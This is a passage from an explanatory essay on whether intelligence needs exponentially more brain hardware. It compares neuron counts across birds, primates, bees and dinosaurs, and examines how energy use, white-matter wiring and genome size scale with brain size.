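If the monkeys' kind of brain were much better, both monkeys should beat their matching birds, and the owl monkey might even beat the macaw. If the number of neurons mattered most, the squirrel monkey and the macaw should beat the other two.

The researchers collected published reports on each animal's genus and wrote summaries that concealed, as far as possible, whether the animal was a bird or a monkey. Then 83 people rated the behaviour for "cognitive complexity". Of these, 77 were online workers who had understood the task, and the other six were a panel that included the survey's author. They also rated how much each category of behaviour reveals about intelligence, and the researchers used these ratings as weights.

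Overall, the two animals with more neurons performed better, and neither birds nor monkeys had a consistent advantage. AI Impacts concludes that the data weakly support the idea that birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons have similar abilities.

The result is weak because it depends almost entirely on tool use. In that category the squirrel monkey scored 3.7 points higher than the owl monkey, and the macaw scored 3.6 points higher than the grey parrot. The researchers had found no reports of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools, so raters were comparing a description of tool use with its absence. Grey parrots do use tools in captivity, and owl monkeys and grey parrots are warier of unfamiliar objects than squirrel monkeys and macaws, so the true difference in ability may be smaller.

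In the other categories, the number of neurons made less difference. For navigation and choice of shelter, the owl monkey scored 1.5 points higher than the macaw despite having half as many neurons. For social behaviour, the macaw scored 1.4 points higher than the owl monkey, but the squirrel monkey, which has more neurons than either, had no clear lead over them. Ratings for the care of young showed no significant differences.

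If pallial neurons are what matters for intelligence, the matching is also flawed. Parrots have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium than monkeys do, so each bird probably had more pallial neurons than the monkey it was matched with. On that theory, the birds should have outperformed the monkeys. Either the theory is wrong or the survey was too crude to detect the birds' advantage.

The second explanation is easy to believe because the raters weren't experts, much of the information on grey parrots came from one author, and nobody had tested the method on species whose ranking by intelligence is known. AI Impacts suggests testing it on humans and chimpanzees. Even a reliable version could reveal little about how fast resource needs grow with intelligence, because the two levels of hardware it compares differ only by a factor of two.

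### Bees and other insects

A honeybee's brain takes up about a cubic millimetre and has roughly a million neurons, less than a thousandth as many as a raven's pallium. Yet bees can learn rules that psychologists once associated with primates. In an experiment that Martin Giurfa and colleagues published in 2001, bees flew into a maze past a coloured sample and found sugar behind whichever of two targets matched it. After training, they also matched black-and-white patterns they hadn't seen before. Bees that had learned the rule with smells could apply it to colours.

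Bumblebees can also improve on what they see others do. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues rewarded bumblebees with sugar water for rolling a small ball to the centre of a platform. Some bees first watched a trained bee move the farthest of three balls. On their own turn, they usually moved the nearest ball, even if it was a different colour, so they weren't just copying the trained bee.

Simple mechanisms could explain some of these feats. In 2018, Alex Cope and colleagues built a computer model of the circuits bees use to learn associations. Cells in the model respond more weakly to a stimulus they have just encountered, so the network can learn to approach or avoid stimuli that produce a weak response. This lets the model solve the matching task without an explicit concept of sameness.

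Counting may also require few neurons. In 2019 Vera Vasas and Lars Chittka showed that a network of four simulated neurons could estimate small numbers if it inspected the items one after another, as a bee does when it flies past them. Bees may not even need to count in number experiments. In 2021 HaDi MaBouDi and colleagues found that they could rely instead on visual cues that tend to change with the number of items, such as how finely broken up a pattern is.

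A simple explanation doesn't make the behaviour less intelligent, since a chimpanzee may also use a shortcut, but it does affect the estimate of the physical resources required. If a few neurons can solve a problem, solving it is no evidence that an animal has the hardware for harder problems, and we can infer little about the general ability of a bee and a monkey from a tie between them.

Insects' abilities are more limited in scale and range. In matching experiments, bees remember the sample for only about five seconds. Macaques can remember where they saw food for at least two minutes, although that task is different. Bees trained only with rewards could barely tell four items from eight. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a puzzle box that took two steps to open. Bees could learn the solution from a trained demonstrator, but none discovered it alone. The demonstrators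 had needed an extra reward for the first step.

AI Impacts adds that some simple animals use tools inflexibly, probably without learning, and that the idea of general intelligence may apply less well to insects. An animal with many separate skills may need extra circuits for each, whereas one with general ability can use the same circuits for new problems. Bees show that individual skills can require very few physical resources. We can't infer from this how many resources general ability requires, because researchers haven't measured it in bees on any scale that also applies to primates.

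The same caution applies to fish, some of which use tools and have other abilities once thought to require a large brain. In each case, the animal's small brain sets an upper limit on how much brain tissue that one skill needs, even if larger-brained animals use more for it.

### Inferring a dinosaur's mind from its skull

A dispute about *Tyrannosaurus rex* has tested how well a neuron count alone can predict ability. In *Theropod dinosaurs had primate-like numbers of telencephalic neurons*, Herculano-Houzel (2022) estimated in several steps how many neurons extinct reptiles had.

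1. Estimate the mass of the brain from the cavity in the fossil skull.
2. Compare brain mass with body mass to decide whether the animal had a bird-like brain or a lizard-like one.
3. Apply the neuronal scaling rule for living birds or living reptiles to get the number of neurons in the telencephalon.
4. Infer abilities from living animals with similar numbers.

By this method, *Tyrannosaurus* had as many telencephalic neurons as a baboon, and *Allosaurus* as many as a monkey. Tetrapod Zoology's *T. rex the Tool Maker* gives an estimate of more than two billion such neurons for the largest theropods, the group of two-legged dinosaurs that includes both. Herculano-Houzel concluded that such animals would have had long lives and flexible cognition.

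Caspar and colleagues rejected this conclusion in *How smart was T. rex?* (2024). One difficulty is that a dinosaur's brain may not have filled its skull cavity. The brain fills 31% to 42% of the cavity in living crocodilians and up to 100% in birds. The choice of scaling rule is a bigger difficulty. Theropods are related to both birds and reptiles, whose brains have very different densities of neurons, according to *Just how brainy was a T. rex?* in Science News Explores.

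Gardner, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data*, repeated the calculation with the data that Caspar and colleagues had used. For a brain that fills 31% of the cavity, which works out at about 110 grams, the rule for reptiles in their phylogenetic regression is

log₁₀ N = 7.18 + 0.71 · log₁₀ M

where N is the number of neurons and M is brain mass in grams. This gives about 420 million neurons. The corresponding rule for birds has constants of 7.74 and 0.84, and gives about 2.8 billion for the same brain. Raising the filled share of the cavity from 31% to 42% would increase the reptile estimate by only a quarter. Whether *Tyrannosaurus* had fewer neurons than a raven or as many as a baboon therefore depends mainly on whether the analyst treats it as a reptile or a bird.

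Gardner and colleagues prefer a lower estimate of 378 million, which allows for the dinosaur's position on the family tree. The estimate's 95% prediction interval runs from about 100 million to 1.3 billion. They agree with Caspar and colleagues that the evidence doesn't point to spectacular intelligence.

Jensen and colleagues later criticised Caspar's team. According to the reply by Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Jensen's team considers telencephalic neuron counts the best available brain measure for predicting cognitive performance in birds and mammals. The team also suggests that warm-blooded animals evolved larger brains with more densely packed neurons because they need more food and must search for it more cleverly. If so, a warm-blooded dinosaur might have resembled a bird in its cognition as well as its metabolism.

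Fossils give little support to the idea that warm blood led to larger brains. Caspar and colleagues point out that theropods were probably already warm-blooded in the Triassic, yet some lineages still had small brains with an ancestral shape about 150 million years later. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* reports that living birds and mammals have brains about six and eight times as large, respectively, as those of reptiles with the same body mass. But that comparison doesn't show when the increase happened or whether warm blood caused it.

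Both teams agree that neuron estimates for dinosaurs are too vague for inferring cognition. According to Caspar and colleagues, they also agree that the link between neurons and performance in living animals is too noisy to support such inferences. The bird and reptile estimates differ sevenfold, or by about 2.7 doublings. At the cylinder task's slopes of 6 to 9 points per doubling, that gap amounts to between 16 and 25 points. Living species scatter around the line for brain volume by nearly 17 points, so even an exact neuron count could leave a dinosaur's score almost as uncertain as the choice between the bird and reptile rules does.

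Caspar and colleagues found that body mass explains about 80% of the variation in telencephalic neuron counts among mammals, 90% among primates and 60% among birds. Even humans and ravens have roughly the number expected for their body mass within their own groups. Caspar and colleagues take this as a sign that larger bodies need more of these neurons. The correlation could also arise because large animals can support more neurons, in which case the extra neurons would be available for other functions. Either way, a giant dinosaur could have had many neurons without any special selection for intelligence.

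Direct evidence that neuron counts predict ability is still scarce. Caspar and colleagues consider the strongest study to be one by Daniel Sol and colleagues, which compared measured neuron counts with reports of wild birds feeding in new ways and allowed for shared ancestry. Birds with more pallial neurons innovated more, but relative measures of the brain also predicted innovation. Within species the results are mixed. Guppies bred for larger brains do better on some tests, while a study of laboratory mice found no benefit from having more neurons.

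One objection to neuron counts has weakened. In 2024, Caspar and colleagues argued that whales have more cortical neurons than humans without being more intelligent, but they withdrew that argument after the new count of 3.2 billion for the minke whale. Neuron counts remain a reasonable guide to average differences between large groups of animals, but they are poor at predicting what one species can do.

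### How much efficiency can vary

The largest well-measured differences between brains are in neurons per gram. An African elephant has about 1.2 million cortical neurons per gram of brain, a human has 11 million, and a raven has around 80 million pallial neurons per gram. An elephant therefore needs nearly 70 times as much brain mass as a raven for the same number of these neurons. An estimate of the brain mass that intelligence requires is almost meaningless unless it specifies the kind of brain.

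Differences in ability per neuron are much less certain. Ravens tied with chimpanzees, which suggests that ravens have up to five or six times as much ability per neuron, but the test was too easy to measure the chimpanzees' limit. Parrots with about as many neurons as crows scored less than half as well, but this may reflect their beaks, their age or the tube used in the test more than their intelligence. The survey found no overall difference between birds and monkeys, although it could have missed a substantial one. It is plausible that some brain designs give several times as much ability per neuron as others, but also that design makes no difference.

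On an exponential curve where each step in ability takes ten times the hardware, the raven's 25-fold saving in volume equals 1.4 steps. That is useful, but it would barely change an estimate like the LessWrong post's 18 orders of magnitude. But birds and mammals are only two designs, and both are made of living cells that have to grow and feed themselves, so the difference between them is a lower limit on how much designs can differ.

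## Working out what extra neurons cost in energy and wiring

Comparing species by neuron count means assuming that every neuron needs the same amount of energy and wiring. If each additional neuron took more energy to run, or more wiring to connect, than the one before it, the resources a brain needs would grow faster than its number of neurons.

### Energy per neuron

Large brains use less energy per gram than small ones. Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, found that a mammal brain's total energy use rises as its volume to the power of 0.86. According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, a brain 100 times as large uses about 50 times as much energy, whereas a body 100 times as large uses only 31 times as much. Karbowski assumed that neurons become sparser as brains grow, and so estimated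 that each neuron uses more energy in a larger brain. But neuron density hardly falls in larger primate brains, so the estimate needed checking against actual neuron counts.

Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, calculated the brain's glucose use per neuron in six species. She multiplied published measurements of glucose use per gram of brain in awake animals by brain mass, then divided by the number of neurons. A human brain uses 0.31 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. For a 1,509 g brain, that is 468 micromoles a minute, or 5.4 per billion neurons.

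| Species | Brain mass | Neurons | Glucose per billion neurons (micromoles per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.42 g | 71 million | 5.2 |
| Rat | 1.8 g | 200 million | 6.1 |
| Squirrel | 5.5 g | 472 million | 7.0 |
| Macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 4.9 |
| Baboon | 149 g | 10.9 billion | 6.0 |
| Human | 1,509 g | 86 billion | 5.4 |

A human has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse, but each human neuron uses almost the same amount of glucose as a mouse neuron. Glucose use per neuron, shown in the last column, varies by about 40% and shows no trend with brain size. In a power-law fit, total glucose use grows as the number of neurons to the power of 0.988, so ten times as many neurons use 9.7 times as much energy.

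The average is 5.79 micromoles of glucose a minute per billion neurons. Over a day that comes to 1.5 g, or about 6 kilocalories. A human brain with 86 billion neurons should need 86 × 6 = 516 kilocalories a day, which is about 25 watts. Its measured glucose use works out at 485 kilocalories a day. The human brain is one of the six in the average, so this isn't an independent check, but leaving it out only raises the prediction to 522.

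Six species is a small sample, and the disputed range of 61 to 99 billion human neurons puts the human figure between 4.7 and 7.7 micromoles, a wider range than the one across all six species. The close agreement is therefore partly luck. The conclusion doesn't depend on that agreement, because even if a human neuron used twice as much energy as a mouse neuron, total energy would grow only as the number of neurons to the power of 1.1.

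The whole-brain average also combines neurons that use very different amounts of energy. A neuron in the cortex uses between 10 and 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum. According to *From fossils to mind*, the human cerebellum has roughly 80% of the brain's neurons but uses about 10% of its energy, while the cortex has roughly 20% of the neurons and uses nearly 60%. By Herculano-Houzel's figures, an extra billion neurons would use about 16 kilocalories a day in the cortex and about 1 in the cerebellum.

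The figure of 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons therefore applies only to brains with the usual mix of cortical and cerebellar neurons, and an elephant has far more cerebellar neurons than usual. At that rate, its 257 billion neurons would need about 1,540 kilocalories a day. Separate rates for the cortex and cerebellum give a combined total of only about 310. Karbowski's rule for volume, scaled up from the human brain, gives about 1,300 for the whole brain. Measuring an elephant's glucose use would be a good way to test whether energy use depends on the number of neurons or on brain volume.

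Neurons that use the same amount of energy may also do different amounts of work. Herculano-Houzel notes that most of a neuron's energy goes on signalling across synapses. If larger neurons have more synapses but no more energy, they must signal less often or less strongly at each one. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* gives this some support, since glucose use per synapse may be five or six times lower in monkeys and humans than in rats and cats.

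### Cheaper neurons and dearer ones

Birds show that neurons can work with less energy than mammalian ones use. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022) describes research in which scientists scanned the brains of pigeons, both awake and under anaesthetic, to estimate how much glucose they used. Pigeon neurons needed only about a third as much as mammalian ones. Onur Güntürkün, who led the team, had expected some saving because bird neurons are small, but not such a large one. He thinks birds' higher body temperature may contribute, along with unidentified factors.

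According to Scientific American, the researchers measured glucose use per gram of brain and took the number of neurons per gram from the 2016 counts of bird brains. Any error in those densities would therefore affect the estimate, but a large energy saving is still plausible. If parrots' neurons use as little energy as pigeons', a blue-and-yellow macaw runs its 3.1 billion neurons on about 6 kilocalories a day, while a squirrel monkey needs about 19 for almost the same number. In the exponential formula, this difference lowers R₀ for energy by a factor of three but doesn't necessarily change b.

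Energy use per gram also differs between regions of a single brain. *Human intelligence*, an article from The Conversation, reports a 2023 experiment in which Valentin Riedl's team scanned 30 people and simultaneously measured glucose use and signalling across the cortex. The regions that expanded most during human evolution used around 67% more energy per gram than those for sensation and movement. The article links the difference to neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that alter how readily neurons communicate. According to the article, the energy use of our ancestors' brains rose at an accelerating rate as these energy-intensive regions grew faster than the rest.

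This acceleration can't last long. If expensive tissue increases from 30% of the cortex to 60%, average energy use per gram rises by 17%. Even a cortex made entirely of expensive tissue would use only 67% more energy per gram than one with none.

More recent work suggests that the energy needed for connectivity depends on which regions are connected. In the preprint *Network-specific metabolic cost of functional connectivity in the human brain*, Tüchler, Falb and colleagues (2026) modelled how glucose demand changes with functional connectivity, the tendency of activity in different regions to rise and fall together. The glucose demand of connectivity was highest in the default mode network, which is most active when people aren't concentrating on the outside world, intermediate in the network for sensation and movement, and lowest in the fronto-temporal network. If more advanced functions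 always needed more energy, we would expect demand in the fronto-temporal network to be higher. *Bridging glucose metabolism and intrinsic functional organization of the human cortex* (2026) also found that the pattern of energy use across the brain follows the layout of its functional connections, especially the strongest ones.

Multiplying the number of neurons by a fixed amount of energy or wiring per neuron therefore gives a rough estimate. But these studies compare regions of human brains, so they can't show that each neuron needs more energy or wiring in larger brains.

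### Why brains don't connect everything

Wiring could be a more serious problem than energy. If every neuron sent a fibre to every other, N neurons would need N(N − 1) connections, or roughly N². For 86 billion neurons, that is about 7 × 10²¹ connections, some 70 million times the estimated 100 trillion synapses in the human brain.

The fibres would also have to be longer in a larger brain. In a brain of volume V, the typical distance between two neurons is proportional to V^(1/3), so N² fibres of fixed thickness fill a volume proportional to N² · V^(1/3). If the fibres take up most of the brain, V is proportional to this product, which gives V ∝ N³. This growth is polynomial rather than exponential, but it is steep, since ten times as many neurons would need a thousand times the volume.

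Real brains don't need a direct connection between every pair of neurons, because signals can pass through intermediate neurons. Suppose that each of the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex sends signals to 6,000 others, about what a hundred trillion synapses would allow if all were in the cortex. A signal could then reach at most 36 million neurons in two steps and 216 billion in three, so three steps could be enough for the whole cortex, and even for one ten times as large. In practice many of the targets overlap, so some signals need more steps. Even so, distant neurons can stay in contact while the number of connections grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

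Changizi (2001), in *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling*, similarly argues that the share of all neurons that one neuron connects to falls as grey matter volume to the power of −1/3, so ten times the grey matter cuts the share by about half. Yet in his account the network's diameter, the number of steps needed to cross it, stays at around two. Two seems too low for individual neurons in a human brain if each has only thousands of connections, but the number of steps probably grows very slowly.

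Scans show that larger primate brains also limit their wiring by directly connecting a smaller share of their regions. In *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* (2021), Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues compared primate brains that differ 350-fold in size. They divided each half of the cortex into 50 regions and looked for direct connections between them using diffusion imaging, which infers the paths of fibres from the movement of water. A galago, a small relative of the lemurs, had 52% of the possible connections, while great apes, including humans, had between 31% and 37%.

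Larger brains also had a smaller proportion of long connections. Connections spanning less than a fifth of the brain's length made up 36% of the total in galagos, 41% in chimpanzees and 60% in humans. The corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, was also smaller relative to the cortex, with one square centimetre for every 90 of cortex in galagos and every 211 in humans. Signals between regions therefore took more steps in larger brains, and neighbouring regions formed tighter clusters.

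The exact percentages are uncertain because diffusion imaging misses some real fibres and shows others that don't exist, and because the sample includes only one scanned brain for several species. The corpus callosum is more reliable evidence because its size is visible on an ordinary scan.

### White matter and signal delays

Even with fewer long connections, wiring takes up a larger share of larger brains. The cortex's outer layer is grey matter, which contains the neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses. The white matter beneath it consists of long axons in fatty insulation. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, found that white matter volume grows faster than grey matter volume, with an exponent of about 1.23. They attributed this to the longer fibres that distant areas of a larger brain need to communicate.

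A simple calculation gives an exponent close to the measured one. If the number of long fibres grows in proportion to the volume of grey matter, G, and their length grows as G^(1/3), the volume of white matter grows as G^(4/3), an exponent of 1.33. The measured exponent is somewhat lower, as we would expect if larger brains have proportionally fewer long fibres.

Studies of primates have found lower exponents still.

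| Source | Animals | Exponent | White matter for ten times the grey matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Sejnowski | Mammals | 1.23 | 17 times |
| *Frontal White Matter Volume* | 18 monkeys and apes | 1.18 | 15 times |
| Ardesch and colleagues | 14 primates | 1.10 | 13 times |

The middle row comes from *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement*. The margins of error in the two primate studies overlap, and both exponents are compatible with 1.2. Ardesch and colleagues describe the share of white matter as growing "exponentially", but they fitted a power law.

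Zhang and Sejnowski's rule doesn't hold for all mammals, though they called it universal in their title. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* found that rodents and primates follow separate curves, and *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* found no single rule across several groups of mammals. In hoofed animals such as deer and giraffes, white matter doesn't outgrow grey matter. The extra cost of wiring therefore depends partly on how the brain's layout has evolved.

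Even at the highest of these exponents, the extra volume is moderate. If a brain starts as half grey matter and half white, multiplying its grey matter by ten makes the whole brain 13.5 times as large and 63% white matter. Multiplying the grey matter by a hundred makes the brain about 194 times as large and 74% white matter. *Cortical Composition Hierarchy Driven by Spine Proportion Economical Maximization* reports that axons and dendrites each fill about a third of the grey matter whatever the size of the brain, so short-range wiring does not take up a growing share of the grey matter.

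Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain. A brain with ten times the volume is 2.15 times as far across, so a signal that took 10 milliseconds to cross the smaller brain takes about 21.5 to cross the larger one through axons of the same thickness. Thicker axons can prevent this delay, because signals in an insulated axon travel at a speed roughly proportional to its diameter. To keep the crossing time the same, an axon twice as long must be twice as thick, which gives it eight times the volume. A brain twice as long also has eight times the volume, so each such axon takes up the same share of the brain as before.

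If signals had to cross a larger brain as quickly as a smaller one, the brain could hold only a fixed number of long axons, however large it became. Larger brains must therefore have longer delays or a smaller proportion of axons that run all the way across. Having proportionally fewer of these axons may explain why related functions tend to gather in one half of the brain. In Ardesch and colleagues' sample, larger brains had more asymmetrical connections.

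### Which costs are linear, polynomial or exponential

The table sets the measured costs beside the cost of connecting every neuron to every other.

| Cost | How it grows | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in mammals | In proportion to neurons | 10 times |
| White matter | As grey matter to the power of 1.10 to 1.23 | 13 to 17 times |
| Delay with axons of fixed thickness | As the cube root of brain volume | 2.2 times |
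| Number of connections if every neuron reached every other | As the square of neurons | 100 times |
| Volume of those connections | As the cube of neurons | 1,000 times |

Energy use grows almost linearly with the number of neurons, and the other requirements grow polynomially, so none grows exponentially. The only steeper requirement would come from adding long axons without limit and without increasing delay, which is impossible with any amount of tissue.

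If the number of neurons needed grows polynomially with intelligence, the energy, wiring and brain mass they require will too. Anyone who thinks that intelligence needs exponentially more hardware must therefore show that it needs exponentially more neurons.

### What a large brain costs an animal

Even if the brain's energy use grows only linearly with its number of neurons, it can exceed what an animal can supply. The adult human brain makes up about 2% of body weight and uses 20–25% of the body's energy at rest. In other vertebrates, the brain uses between 2% and 10% of that energy.

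An orangutan's brain is about a third the size of ours, so Herculano-Houzel estimates that it has about 30 billion neurons and needs 180 kilocalories a day. When fruit is scarce, a female takes in at most about 1,800 kilocalories a day and loses weight. Twice as many neurons would require another 180 kilocalories a day. Orangutans feed for four or five hours a day, so eating that much more at the same rate would take less than half an hour, but they would have to find the extra food when there is already too little.

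In 2012 Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel extended this argument to feeding time. A larger ape can eat more per hour, but its body's energy needs increase by even more, so it has less time left to feed a large brain. They argued that great apes have had to trade brain size against body size, which would explain why gorillas have much larger bodies than ours but far fewer neurons. By their calculation, a person living on raw food would have to eat for more than nine hours a day. They proposed that cooking removed this limit for our ancestors, because cooked food is quicker to eat and yields more energy.

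Cooking is only one possible explanation of how our ancestors fed their brains. In *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates*, Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022) report that humans use up to 800 kilocalories a day more than other great apes. They credit hunting and gathering, efficient walking and help with raising children for making this possible. The human brain needs about 340 kilocalories a day more than the orangutan's, which is less than half of that increase, so an explanation also has to account for the rest of the extra food.

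The brain needs a steady supply of energy as well as a large one, because even a short interruption can damage it. The fuel the body makes from fat can cover only 60–70% of the brain's needs. Heldstab and colleagues cite a study of 1,104 mammal species in which hibernators had smaller brains for their body size than related species that stay active. Migratory birds also have smaller brains than birds that stay in one place, and the farther a species migrates, the smaller its brain.

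The brain's energy burden is greatest in young animals. The brain can take more than half of a growing animal's energy, and in human children it uses so much glucose that the body grows more slowly. Mammals and birds with relatively large brains have longer pregnancies or incubation, mature later and reproduce less often. Help from others can reduce this burden. Among mammals, species in which fathers care for the young tend to have larger brains, but help from other group members, which is less reliable, has no such effect.

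Heldstab and colleagues conclude that a species can sustain a larger brain either by getting more energy more steadily or by using less energy for other functions. It is less clear what animals cut back on. One well-known proposal is that they evolved larger brains by evolving smaller guts. Evidence from some fish, frogs and toads supports it, but there is little or none from birds, bats or primates. Mammals with larger brains tend to have less body fat, although humans have large brains and plenty of fat.

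### Guppies bred for larger brains

Species differ in too many other ways for comparisons between them to show whether a larger brain causes better performance or lower fertility. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues therefore bred guppies, small fish that give birth to live young, for brain size. They selected fish with large brains relative to their body size in three lines, and fish with relatively small brains in three others.

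Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, counted neurons in 53 female guppies from the fifth generation. Those from the large-brained lines had brains about 15.4% heavier, with 11.9% more neurons. The telencephalon also had more neurons, but it made up the same share of the brain's mass. The brain had grown without any obvious change in its layout, so this experiment is one of the closest animal equivalents to adding hardware to a fixed design.

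In earlier tests, the large-brained fish were better at learning to tell numbers apart, learning a maze and reversal learning, in which an animal must change its choice after the reward moves. They were also better at avoiding predators and choosing between mates. The two groups had equally sharp sight, so better vision doesn't explain the difference.

The results are surprisingly good for such a small change in the brain. An increase of 15.4% is about a fifth of a doubling. At the 5.5 points per doubling that fits different species' scores on the cylinder task, it would add only about one percentage point, far too little for an ordinary experiment to detect. The comparison is rough because the tests were different. Still, extra neurons may help more within a species than they appear to help between species, or the breeding may have changed more than brain size.

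The second possibility is hard to exclude because all these tests used fish from the same six lines. If the large-brained lines also happened to become bolder or hungrier, that could produce the same misleading advantage in every test. Repeating the breeding with a new population would be a much stronger check than testing the existing lines again.

Heldstab and colleagues cite the large-brained fish as evidence that larger brains go with smaller guts, a weaker immune response and less frequent reproduction. Only the link with reproduction has clear parallels in birds and mammals. As with guts, studies of birds and rodents have not found that species with larger brains have weaker immune systems.

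*Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus* (Goncerzewicz, Bonda-Ostaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compares mice bred for high or low metabolic rate, the energy an animal uses at rest. Mice with the high rate had better cognitive abilities, although their hippocampus was no larger. It had more densely packed neurons and more of an enzyme that indicates how much energy neurons use. Comparing size alone would not have revealed the differences in ability or energy use.

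### Why a high price for an animal doesn't mean a steep curve

The rarity of highly intelligent animals doesn't show that intelligence requires a lot of resources, because evolution favours animals that leave more descendants, whether or not they are more intelligent. A more intelligent guppy that has fewer young may leave fewer descendants. Brain size should stop increasing when the next few neurons would lose an animal more offspring than they save, even if those neurons would add as much ability as the ones before them.

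A fixed energy budget can also set a sharp limit on the number of neurons, even when energy use rises only linearly. An animal with 90 kilocalories a day to spare can feed 15 billion more neurons at 6 kilocalories per billion, but not 16 billion, even though the last billion would need no more energy than the first. The limit depends on how much food the animal can find. This is consistent with the small brains of hibernators and long-distance migrants, which have the tightest energy budgets. These cases show how large a brain an animal can feed, but not how much ability it gains from each neuron.

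The human brain uses 516 kilocalories a day, or 0.6 kilowatt-hours, which is enough to run a three-kilowatt electric kettle for 12 minutes. At the same energy use per neuron, a brain with ten times as many neurons would need about 250 watts. That would be far too much for an ape to sustain, but it is very little power for a household.

If each step in ability took ten times the neurons, a mind would need 25 kilowatts after three steps and 250 gigawatts after ten. If neurons grew as the square of ability, a mind ten times as able as a person would need 2.5 kilowatts. The energy per neuron is the same in both cases.

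## Checking whether intelligence needs a larger genome

Growing a brain also requires instructions, which an animal inherits mainly as DNA. If each step in intelligence multiplied the length of these instructions, more intelligent animals should have much longer genomes.

### Genome length and gene number

The longest genomes belong to organisms with small brains or no brain. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. *The inbred newt genome unveils molecular mechanisms of behavior, development, and regeneration* gives 32 billion for the axolotl, a Mexican salamander, and between 37 and 91 billion for three species of lungfish. According to *Hellbender Genome Sequences Shed Light on Genomic Expansion*, salamander genomes range from 14 to 120 billion base pairs, so even the shortest is more than four times as long as ours. Ferns have no neurons, yet *Evolution of genome space occupation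 in ferns* found that their genomes vary 630-fold in length, up to 147 billion base pairs in *Tmesipteris obliqua*, one of the longest genomes known.

The figures for apes in the table come from Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*.

| Organism | Genome (billion base pairs) | Relative to human |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Typical bird | 1–1.5 | 0.3–0.5 |
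| Human | 3.1 | 1 |
| Chimpanzee | 3.14 | 1 |
| Gorilla | 3.55 | 1.1 |
| Axolotl | 32 | 10 |
| South American lungfish | 91 | 29 |
| Largest salamander genome | 120 | 39 |
| *Tmesipteris obliqua* (fern) | 147 | 48 |

The C-value is the amount of DNA in one copy of an organism's genome. It does not correspond to the organism's complexity, and biologists call this mismatch the C-value paradox.

Gene numbers don't follow complexity either. The roundworm has 302 neurons and roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, about as many genes as a person. A person has some 285 million times as many neurons as the worm, but a genome only 31 times as long. *The Lungfish Transcriptome* found more than 20,000 protein-coding genes in the West African lungfish, and Yoo and colleagues counted between 22,114 and 23,735 in each ape species they studied. Across plants, animals and fungi, longer genomes do tend to have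 more genes, but *Genomic Gigantism is not Associated with Reduced Selection Efficiency in Neotropical Salamanders* (Rios-Carlos, Segovia-Ramírez and colleagues, 2024) notes that the relation is far too weak to explain giant genomes.

A gene count is only a rough measure of how many instructions a genome contains. Cells can cut and rejoin the RNA copy of one gene in several ways to make different proteins, and much of the DNA outside genes controls when and where cells use each gene.

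### What fills a long genome

Repeats make up most of the extra length in giant genomes. Many are transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. *Investigation of the activity of transposable elements* reports that repeats make up 65.6% of the assembled axolotl genome. The remaining third is about 11 billion base pairs, over three times the length of the whole human genome. Some of it lies in unusually long introns, the parts of a gene's message that cells remove before making a protein. Some is probably very old repeats that have mutated too much to be recognized.

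Copying can lengthen a genome quickly. *Giant lungfish genome elucidates the conquest of land by vertebrates* estimates that early lungfish genomes grew by more than 160 million base pairs every million years, enough to add the length of a human genome in about 19 million years. Yet lungfish kept much the same body form for some 400 million years.

The same process explains much of the variation among apes, whose genomes are more than half repeats. A gorilla's genome is 390 million base pairs longer than a Bornean orangutan's. More than three-quarters of the difference is satellite DNA, which consists of short sequences repeated end to end. Gorillas have about 460 million base pairs of it, and Bornean orangutans have about 160 million.

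The C-value paradox doesn't prove that intelligent animals can manage with few instructions, because repeats lengthen a genome without adding many new instructions. The useful part of the genome might still grow with intelligence while the repeats hide the trend. Nobody can measure the useful part exactly, but it can't be longer than the whole genome.

### The information budget

Each position in the genome holds one of four chemical letters, and choosing one of four takes two bits. The human genome can therefore hold at most

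3.1 billion × 2 = 6.2 billion bits

or 775 megabytes, slightly more than a compact disc. The real content is smaller, because repeats carry little information and because the same genome has to build the liver, the skeleton and everything else.

A human brain has about a hundred trillion synapses. Even if the whole genome described only these synapses, it could provide just one bit for every 16,000 of them. *Lost in translation* makes a similar comparison and points out that even one bit per synapse is an implausibly low estimate of what a full description would take.

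A list of connections would need much more than one bit per synapse, because each entry has to identify the neuron at the other end. Picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36 bits. The full list would take 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 450 terabytes, which is about 580,000 times what the human genome can hold. The roundworm's genome, by contrast, has room to list the worm's connections more than 2,000 times. It can hold 200 million bits, and the worm's 302 neurons have about 91,000 possible connections, at one bit each.

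The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain and for learning, and leave the individual connections to growth and experience. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of such rules. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors" specifies a grid of any size. Neurons can also carry chemical tags on their surfaces, so that a growing fibre connects only to cells with the right tag. A genome can describe one small circuit that the brain repeats many times.

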